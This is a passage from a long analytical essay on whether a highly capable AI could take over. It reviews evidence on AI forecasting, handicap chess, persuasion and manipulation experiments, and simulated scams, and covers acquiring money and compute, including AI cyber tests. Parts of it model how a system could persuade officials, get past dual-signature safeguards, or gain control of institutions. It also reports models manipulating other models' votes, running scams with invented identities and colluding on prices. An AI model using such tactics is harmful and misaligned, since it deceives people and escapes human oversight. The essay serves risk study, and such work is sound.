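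The 2026 update also included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, and METR's staff judged that none of the AI evaluations designed by models were useful. But newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

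Figures from inside AI companies suggest that ordinary work is much harder for models than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's and Google's results on their own employees' tasks with estimates based on METR's chart. For the same models at 80 per cent reliability, the chart-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam discusses the objection that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible, but a gap this large is still a good reason not to treat a 27-hour horizon as evidence that a model can manage a 27-hour strategic task.

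### Evidence from forecasting

Strategy depends on predicting events, which forecasting tournaments test directly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible because the events are partly random, and that good human forecasters are already near the limit of accuracy.

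The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of its ten best bots since 2024. *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the spring 2026 comparison, in which the teams answered 99 questions on subjects from petrol prices to elections. The professionals had three days to discuss and answer each question, while the bots submitted their forecasts in the last hour and a half. Metaculus picked the ten bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the 99 couldn't get a bot onto the team.

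For an event that happens, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b / p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the professionals gave it. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The last column of the table shows what each average score would mean on a single yes-or-no question.

| Season | Bots' average score | If the professionals gave the outcome 60%, the bots gave it |
|---|---|---|
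| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The summer result, reported in December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 93 per cent of the time. The best individuals were still human. Professionals took the top four places, but they held only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

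In the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete as individuals, people took the first two places in the tournament before last and an AI system came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* called this a statistical dead heat, since luck plays a large part over about fifty questions. An AI won the Cup for the first time in September 2026, when AI systems took the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

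Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, at least for teams, but only because the bots and the professionals are tied. The tie could mean that both teams are close to the limit of what anyone could predict, or that the bots are overtaking the professionals and happen to be level now. The table doesn't show which explanation is right. The bots gained nearly 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, but their gain of one more point by the summer is too small to distinguish from chance.

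A better test would be to average the two teams' forecasts. If the average were clearly more accurate than either team's forecasts, each team would have known something the other missed, so neither could have been at the ceiling. If it were no more accurate, both teams might be at the ceiling, or they might rely on the same news and make the same mistakes.

Results on ForecastBench, a separate test, also suggest rough equality. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction. But the superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the comparison relied on extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to that extrapolation and points out that the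 questions in Metaculus's comparisons are all short-term. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but its point about short-term questions matters for takeover plans that would take years.

Even a real ceiling on forecasting accuracy would limit planning less than it seems to. The ceiling applies to a given set of questions and to the information forecasters have, and a system that had broken into a government's email would have better information. A planner can also choose which events its plan depends on, while tournament forecasters answer questions set by the organizers. It can even cause some events itself, which makes them much easier to predict.

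### Chess with missing pieces

Chess offers a way to measure how far skill can make up for fewer resources, because the stronger player can start with pieces missing. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, an amateur rated about 1,100, played Stockfish 14, a program rated about 3,550. Grandmasters are typically rated above 2,500. With equal pieces, titotal's estimated chance of winning was about one in a million.

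When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by avoiding blunders and exchanging pieces whenever possible. By the usual point values, titotal began with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30 per cent. Exchanging all the bishops and knights makes it 27 to 18, a lead of 50 per cent, and leaves Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to win once.

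titotal was replying to an analogy by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles compares people fighting a superintelligent system to an amateur playing a grandmaster, where the details don't matter because the amateur will lose. titotal answers that an extra queen changes the result, and that some disadvantage in resources will defeat any level of intelligence.

That conclusion is sound, but the experiment understates the necessary advantage because Stockfish plans for an opponent who makes no mistakes. Against such an opponent, a game without a queen is hopeless, so the program has little reason to prefer moves that would confuse a person. Volunteers have since adapted another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces against people. It keeps positions complicated and waits for errors.

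| Leela's handicap | Human opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No rook | 17 strong players, long games | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| No rook | Hikaru Nakamura, fast games | Leela won 9.5 to 4.5 |
| No knight | Hikaru Nakamura, fast games | Leela won 14 to 2 |
| No queen, opponent without a knight | Jeffery Xiong, fast games | Xiong won 20 to 14 |

The long games come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), which estimates that a player would need a rating of about 2,400 to break even with an extra rook. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* is the source for Nakamura, one of the best players in the world. The last row comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), which describes a prize for the first titled player to finish ahead. Several grandmasters failed before Xiong won it.

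A planner can therefore overcome a much larger disadvantage if it has a good model of its opponents' weaknesses. AIXI would learn such a model from experience instead of assuming perfect play. In the matches, people with an extra rook also played about 600 rating points better in long games than in fast ones, even though Leela moved quickly in both. A player with a 600-point advantage can expect to score about 97 per cent. People would lose the benefit of extra time in a conflict that moved at the speed of computers, unless they could slow it down, for example by disconnecting systems.

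The numbers don't carry over to a real conflict. Chess has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and a program can simulate any move perfectly before making it. Leela's versions for games with missing pieces had played more than a million games online by December 2025. A system couldn't practise a takeover that way because it has no exact simulator of governments and people.

Other differences favour the more intelligent side. titotal lists secret information, new technology and betrayal, none of which exists in chess. One reader of titotal's essay objected that a superintelligent system would hide the conflict until it was sure to win, whereas a chess player knows from the first move that there is an opponent. But a system discovered early might be at a larger disadvantage than a player missing a queen, which is worth less than a quarter of the player's starting points. The system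 might face all the world's armies while still relying on people for its electricity.

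## Persuading and manipulating people

A system that relies on people for electricity, repairs and physical work has to get at least some of them to cooperate. Many people doubt that a high intelligence score would help much with this, because solving problems and winning people over seem to be separate skills. For example, Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, found in 1847 that far fewer mothers died after childbirth if doctors disinfected their hands, but he failed to convince most of his colleagues. Listeners can also refuse without finding the flaw in an argument, for instance by hanging up or by always requiring a second signature before releasing money.

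The usual reply is that people are part of the environment, so AIXI can predict listeners as it predicts opponents or the weather. Suppose it needs an official to approve a new data centre. If it estimates from experience that she approves 30 per cent of requests that stress jobs and 60 per cent of those that stress national security, it will stress security. It doesn't need charm for this, though it would imitate charm if that worked. It could also learn from the great deal that people have written about one another. On this view, Semmelweis failed because he misjudged his audience (he publicly accused some of his critics of murder), and a better reasoner would have tried something else.

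This is correct for an ideal agent, but a perfect model of a listener only identifies the best message available. If the official would refuse whatever anyone told her, the model would predict a refusal for every message. Even an ideal persuader is therefore limited by how persuadable people are.

Predictions about how persuasive AI will become differ widely. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence (quoted in Tadepalli 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. The condition about self-interest matters because most experiments only ask people for an opinion, which they can change without giving anything up.

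### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting the data.

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy. They then discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a partner who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the shift in opinion compared with that group.

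| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations each | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | Three weeks' notice and about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
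| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, spent with a coaching tool | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which issues to debate and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and check what the AI would have said at any point. After using it, they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation but were only about one point more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. The highest estimate for any individual human persuader was still four points below the AI average.

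In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

### Why the AI won

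The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also tested an AI that wrote about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0.

The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in average persuasive effect. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

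The number of claims may not be the whole explanation, because there are only thirteen group averages, and slowing the AI down also made participants enjoy the conversation less and feel less understood. Adding claims probably also brings diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 came with about four extra points. If each further tripling added the same amount, the next four points would take about 114 claims, all of which the listener would have to read.

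These results only partly support the idea that a good enough reasoner can model people like anything else. The AI seems to have won by doing what debaters do, but faster, rather than by working out what would sway a particular person. Even at human speed, though, it matched some of the world's best debaters after they had prepared for weeks, and a real system wouldn't have to slow down. Its advantage might be smaller in a meeting, where nobody can deliver 300 words in a second, or against an official who had another AI shorten and check incoming messages.

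People's attitudes to machines may also help AI persuade them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people assume that an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it. However, one of the questions was whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people might argue harder when the stakes are higher, such as over control of a power station.

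### Whether persuasion follows general capability

If persuasion came with general intelligence, more capable models should be more persuasive. In 2025, Hackenburg led a study of 19 language models with tens of thousands of British participants. According to a summary by the Oxford researcher Felix Simon, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but further training aimed at persuasion made a bigger difference. Telling a model to fill its replies with information also worked well, while tailoring the arguments to the listener's attitudes and background did little.

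*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, summarises an earlier experiment with human participants that found a strong positive correlation between a model's general capability and its success at changing opinions. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but the two are compatible because developers can make a model more capable through better training without making it larger. Some of that training may also make it more persuasive.

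The newer tests by Liu and colleagues show no such pattern. Models tried to manipulate another AI model's vote, and their success rates ranged from 65.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 94.4 per cent for a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. A much smaller ByteDance model succeeded 91.7 per cent of the time. But an AI voter may respond very differently from a person, so the earlier experiment is better evidence about people.

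Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared how well leading models persuade people. In August 2025, they asked Americans whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Some participants first watched a 30-to-60-second campaign video in favour of the policy, and others first discussed the policy with an AI that argued for it.

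| Source of persuasion | Increase in the share of people supporting the policy |
|---|---|
| Campaign video | 13.5 percentage points |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 percentage points |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 percentage points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 percentage points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 percentage points |

Grok 4 came last among the models, even though its developer had recently reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a difficult test of expert knowledge. The differences between models are small enough that chance could explain some of them, but Claude also came first when the topic was the minimum wage. The advice to provide lots of information made three of the models slightly more persuasive but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

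An earlier comparison in a similar setting, using an older Claude model, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to newer models being more generally capable. That is plausible, but a conversation also gives a persuader more opportunities than a one-minute video.

The average result in older studies is much less impressive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people of 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. If opinions on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, this would be half a point. The results varied a lot between studies. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and four of the seven studies used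 single written messages, where writing quickly is no advantage. The average is therefore weak evidence about how persuasive newer models are in live conversation.

Developers can also train a model directly for persuasion. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) first trained a small model with 8 billion parameters on conspiracy theories, because it otherwise refused to write persuasive texts. Further training on persuasive arguments made its texts 0.3 standard deviations more effective. Texts by GPT-4, a larger and more capable model, were no more persuasive in this experiment than a neutral text.

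General capability therefore seems to help, but a weaker model with the right training can be more persuasive than a stronger one without it, so a system's general score is a poor substitute for testing its persuasiveness directly. An agent with a very high Legg-Hutter score might still train itself to persuade, since agents that learn from experience score higher. It could try different messages on many people and keep the ones that worked, as long as enough people were willing to listen.

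### Outside the laboratory

Participants in experiments have agreed to take part and usually get paid. Simon thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. According to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in the journal *Science*, only 73 out of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. Even if each of the 73 shifted by 13 points, the average opinion among all 8,000 would move by only about 0.12 points.

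The need to reach people also limits how much money AI can save, because a campaign has to pay to get voters into a conversation even though the conversation itself costs very little. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

The effects of persuasion also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically about ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

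Tadepalli concludes that success in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. He argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, we should see it working, and he finds no evidence that it is. Linch (2026) agrees more cautiously in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, that AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab. Linch adds that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or computer security.

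A lack of visible effects is better evidence against large effects than against small ones. Nobody knows how a particular election would have gone without AI, so a shift of half a percentage point could easily go unnoticed. Organisations that use AI to influence people covertly also have no reason to publish their results.

Some of these obstacles would matter less in a takeover than in an election. Persuasion that fades within months would still be enough if the person only had to do one thing, such as approve a payment the same afternoon. A system also wouldn't have to start a conversation with people who already use it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and that nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effects.

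### Trust and simulated scams

Fraud is closer than political debate to what a takeover would need, because the victim has to do something and often loses money. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) reported that 46 per cent of participants complied with a chatbot's request and 18 per cent with a human's. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, August 2026) repeated these figures, but the "human scammers" were university employees with six hours of training.

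The experiment imitated romance-baiting, in which criminals spend weeks gaining someone's trust before steering them towards a fake investment. Twenty-two people texted with two strangers for a week, without knowing that one of them was an AI. On the last day, each stranger asked them to install a harmless app. About ten people did so for the AI and four for the human. Participants also reported trusting the AI more than the human.

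The size of the gap is very uncertain because the study had so few participants. The AI also recommended a productivity app, while the humans recommended a puzzle game, so some participants may simply have preferred the productivity app. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and would probably have done better than the employees.

To pass as human, the AI aimed for messages of 10 to 30 words, made small typing errors and waited before replying, so its success did not depend on writing at length or quickly. It remembered what people had told it, asked about their lives and got in touch when a conversation went quiet. Participants sent it between 70 and 80 per cent of all their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". Patience and constant attention may therefore also make an AI persuasive, and one system can offer them to thousands of people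 at once. In this case, however, the AI only persuaded people to install a free app.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, many of them victims of human trafficking. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on finding targets and building trust, mostly by following scripts. The operations already used AI to translate, polish and draft messages. But their most skilled people handled the final stage, in which the victim hands over money, because it required improvising and responding to resistance. The interviewees considered this stage too important to risk automating. These findings reflect what criminals trusted AI to do by 2025, so they don't establish what a more capable system could do.

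Models can carry out a simpler scam from beginning to end, at least against other models. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) describes 1,200 simulated conversations that cast ten AI models as a seller who offers a free item online and asks the buyer to pay for delivery. Eight of the ten played the seller in almost every conversation. When a model played the seller, the buyer paid 73 per cent of the time. The buyers were also AI models, and the voting tests by Liu and colleagues suggest that such models give in easily, so people might be harder to fool. Only one type of buyer reliably stopped the scam, though the most willing sellers got past it by inventing an identity.

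### From opinions to assets

None of these experiments directly tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about people acting against their own interest. Many people are happy to give a few pence to charity, and installing a harmless app isn't against anyone's interest. Researchers can't ethically persuade someone to hand over their life savings.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can assess, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. In nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, Google's Gemini 3 Pro pursued a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health. Participants could then act on their views, including with real money.

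The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between countries and between subjects. Using manipulative tactics more often didn't consistently make it more successful. The comparison group read one-sided information cards, so these results don't show whether AI would outperform a trained human persuader.

Even if the prediction is correct, an AI might not need to persuade people to act against their own interest. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that benefits them. A very capable AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both sides. For example, it might offer a struggling electricity company cheap, excellent maintenance in return for access to the company's control systems. The company would have good reasons to accept, and so might a hundred others, even if together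 they gave the AI a dangerous amount of control.

Some requests offer the listener no such benefit, so a system would have to rely on making people willing enough to agree. Suppose officials' willingness to hand over control of a large fund is normally distributed on a 100-point scale, with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, and that an official agrees at 60 or above. About one in 32,000 would agree without any persuasion. If a conversation raised everyone's willingness by 13 points, about as much as AI moved opinions on policy, roughly one in 290 would agree. That is more than 100 times as many, but nearly everyone would still refuse.

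A system could approach officials until one agreed, but each refusal would risk exposure. If 5 per cent of those who refused reported the attempt, the system would have only about a 6.5 per cent chance of finding a willing official before being reported. Requiring a second official's signature would be an even stronger safeguard, because only about one pair in 83,000 would both agree if they decided independently.

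However, the officials might not decide independently. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* raises the possibility that an AI could also influence a person's close allies, constituents and social media. Two officials who read the same AI-written briefings might both approve a transfer, each taking the other's signature as confirmation.

Governments have long relied on advisers with their own biases and interests, and have usually coped. They can compare several advisers' opinions and reject recommendations that seem wrong. This protection weakens if decisions become so complicated that officials can't judge the advice even with help. Officials might then routinely approve whatever an AI system recommended, so the system wouldn't have to change anyone's mind.

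## Acquiring money, computing power and control of institutions

Control of most resources depends on other people recognising it. An official's signature releases money only because a government has authorised the official and a bank honours the signature. A factory belongs to its owner because courts, banks, staff and police treat it as the owner's, and the title deed would be worth very little if they stopped. To gain control of money, data centres or a ministry, an AI system would need either this recognition or enough force to do without it. Critics doubt that intelligence helps much with either, because the most intelligent people rarely rule.

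### Authority, trust and starting position

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. He then noticed that this would make Stalin the most intelligent person in history. In his view, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get lots of people to work with you. He writes that "the physicists are not running the world", and that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate.

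Stalin wouldn't rank first by Legg-Hutter score, because the score separates an agent from its position. Stalin's office was part of his environment, and his score would also depend on how well his policy did in environments where he started as a clerk or a castaway. The score therefore measures how well an agent can use whatever position it has, which may include getting a better one, but it doesn't measure the position itself. Two agents could have the same score even if one started as a head of state and the other as a program that no bank will accept as a customer.

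Narayanan and Kapoor also divide "intelligence" into capability and power, and they use this distinction to reject the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour unnecessary (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a bank that needs a licence doesn't get one sooner by having smarter software. They add that people owe their abilities more to their tools than to their biology. AI is one of those tools, so better AI also makes people more capable.

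In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, lists money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness among the things besides intelligence that help in gaining power. Grace knows of no reason why an advantage in intelligence should eventually outweigh a disadvantage in all of these. Suppose Charlotte is cleverer than David, but David starts with 1,000 times as much money, which grows by 5 per cent a year. If Charlotte's money grows by 10 per cent a year, she needs nearly 150 years to catch up. If it doubles every year, she needs about 11. Any lasting difference in growth rates eventually overcomes any head start, so the dispute is about whether intelligence produces such a difference, and whether David would try to stop Charlotte from catching up.

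### What test scores predict

*Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) examined how intelligence relates to income, using a survey that had followed the same Americans since 1979. With a variety of other factors held constant, each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year. At that rate, someone with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98 per cent of people's, would earn roughly $7,000 to $18,500 more a year than someone with an IQ of 100. A psychology textbook from Macmillan gives the correlation between scores and later income among the 7,403 participants as 0.30, so scores account for only about 9 per cent of the variation in income.

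Wealth had even less to do with test scores. Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007) reports that Zagorsky found no strong relationship between the two. Of the participants with an IQ above 125, 6 per cent had reached the limit on a credit card and 11 per cent occasionally missed payments. Zagorsky suspects that people with high scores save less of what they earn.

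*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their results on a compulsory military test. Ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Above that it levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, a level that about one man in six exceeds. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men in the income bracket just below, though they earned twice as much (Linköping University, 2023). Ability also did not explain differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament. The study covered only Swedish men and measured only cognitive skills (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

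Exceptional ability could still help people a great deal in reaching the top, despite the Swedish plateau. Suppose that 10,000 men include 100 who are exceptional and 2,000 who are merely able, and that an exceptional man has a 10 per cent chance of getting a top job while an able man has a 2 per cent chance. Then 10 exceptional men and 40 able ones get top jobs. Four out of five men at the top are not exceptional, even though an exceptional man is five times as likely to get there. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model in which early success also makes later success more likely. In that model, the most successful people can be less skilled on average than the moderately successful, because so many of them had a lucky start.

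These studies also measure what people got, which depends partly on what they tried to get. A professor with an old car may prefer research to money. The correlations therefore probably understate how much intelligence would help an agent that was trying to acquire these things. But many clever people try to get rich or win elections and fail.

### Beyond the human range

Even if ability is only weakly related to income among people, a much larger difference in ability could have a very strong effect. This would happen, for example, in a simplified model where ability and income both follow a bell curve, their correlation is 0.30, and the relationship stays linear however far ability rises.

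| Difference in ability between two people | Chance that the abler one earns more |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 2 standard deviations (30 IQ points) | 67% |
| 5 standard deviations | 87% |
| 10 standard deviations | 99% |

Luck and family background matter just as much in the last row as in the first, but the difference in ability far outweighs them. This assumes that the straight line continues beyond the range of human scores, which nobody can check because there are no people there to test. The IQ scale also stops being meaningful at such scores, since it only ranks people against one another, and an IQ of 200 would correspond to about one person in 77 billion. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines learning that some future AI has an IQ of 6,455, and concludes that we would have no idea what it could actually do.

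Grace denies that the human range is so narrow. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while the gap between random moves and amateur play is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points. Chess programs also took from the 1950s until 1997 to get from amateur level to world champion. If people differ this much, evidence about how they fare should count for more. That seems fair, but she compares the human range with the range below it, and a takeover would depend on the range above it. Grace calls this upper range "headroom" and thinks it varies from task to task. There is none in noughts and crosses, which a careful child can play perfectly, and probably not much in the design of forks. She guesses that there is a lot in general.

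### People and other species

Introductions to AI risk often argue instead that people dominate other animals because people are more intelligent, so a machine more intelligent than people would dominate them. *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), a review of Bostrom's book, gives the counterexample of an elephant, which does not control the mouse's world. Davis also points out that brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, but that the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power.

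Grace thinks the comparison wrongly attributes human power to individual intelligence. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from discoveries that millions of people made and passed on, and from the banks, laws and communications that let strangers work together. Without these, Grace writes, individual intelligence gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". For the same reason, she doesn't expect a machine somewhat smarter than one person to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with someone as brilliant as John von Neumann working on it.

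However, this explanation of human dominance is less reassuring about AI than it may seem. An AI system, unlike a chimpanzee, can read the books that made Bob rich. Grace's own best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating with one another. They could also put in as many years of work as a large project's staff. If 10,000 copies each think at 30 times human speed, they do 300,000 years' worth of thinking in a year, about as many years as 100,000 people work in three. But much of the work on the Manhattan Project was building and running factories, which thinking can't replace.

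Davis gives little weight to speed, because a machine that runs ten times as fast only saves time, and a slower one could eventually do the same things. MIRI replies that saving time is exactly the ability to worry about. Bostrom considers a millionfold speed-up over the human brain physically possible, which would let an agent do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. MIRI seems right where there is an opponent. For example, a thief who can work out how to empty an account may still fail if he is too slow to finish before the bank opens on Monday.

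MIRI also suggests that someone sent back a thousand years, with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted, could conceivably gain dominant wealth and power. But this traveller has the technology as well as the knowledge. With the knowledge alone, the traveller would be like a well-read Alice, who knows what an antibiotic is but can't make one without a laboratory.

### Earning money

The simplest way for an AI system to get resources is to earn them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an early attempt, in which the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, employees talked the model into selling them tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value.

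The second phase used newer models and better software, including a system for keeping track of customers. Anthropic reports that the business largely eliminated loss-making weeks, even though it had expanded to New York and London. The Decoder adds that legal issues and manipulation by customers still caused problems. A similar kiosk in a newspaper's offices did much worse, although it had a second AI agent as its chief executive. Futurism reports that this business started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

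Andon Labs, which helped Anthropic set up the shop, also tests models in a simulation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A model's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about $63,000.

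In an August 2026 version of the test, three models ran competing vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began to coordinate prices, and that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This isn't directly comparable with the $63,000, because the three machines competed for the same customers.

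Models have done worse at starting a real business from nothing. Bottleneck Labs gave seven models a computer, $300 in a real bank account, a way to take payments, and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. According to Build Fast with AI's *AI News Today September 8 2026* (2026), none of them earned a dollar from a real customer. Running the models cost $2,833, and they spent another $360 on purchases. Many people would also have failed to find a customer in three days, so the result reflects the difficulty of starting a business quickly more than what an agent could earn in a year. Project Vend went from losses to profits between one generation of models and the next, so none of these results shows a lasting limit.

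A profitable agent would still not own its profits. The shop's revenue belongs to Anthropic, and Grace expects that AI systems in general will receive no wages, so their work will enrich their owners. An agent that kept $11,182 and doubled it every year would need about 26 years to reach a trillion dollars. If it doubled the money every month, it would need about 26 months, but banks, tax authorities and whoever was losing the money it gained would have demanded an explanation long before then.

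### Fraud and computer intrusion

Fraud is a faster way to get money than earning it, and an AI that is good at winning people's trust might be good at it. Keeping stolen money is harder than taking it. In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank ordered transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account in New York. Banks stopped most of the transfers, and the thieves got away with about $81 million. That was one of the largest bank thefts in history, but it was less than the cost of one large data centre.

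Taking over computers is a more direct route to computing power, which an AI system could use to run more copies of itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well models can take over computers. Its hardest test is a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which has strong protections and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. A model had first beaten an earlier, weakly defended network only in April. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figures.

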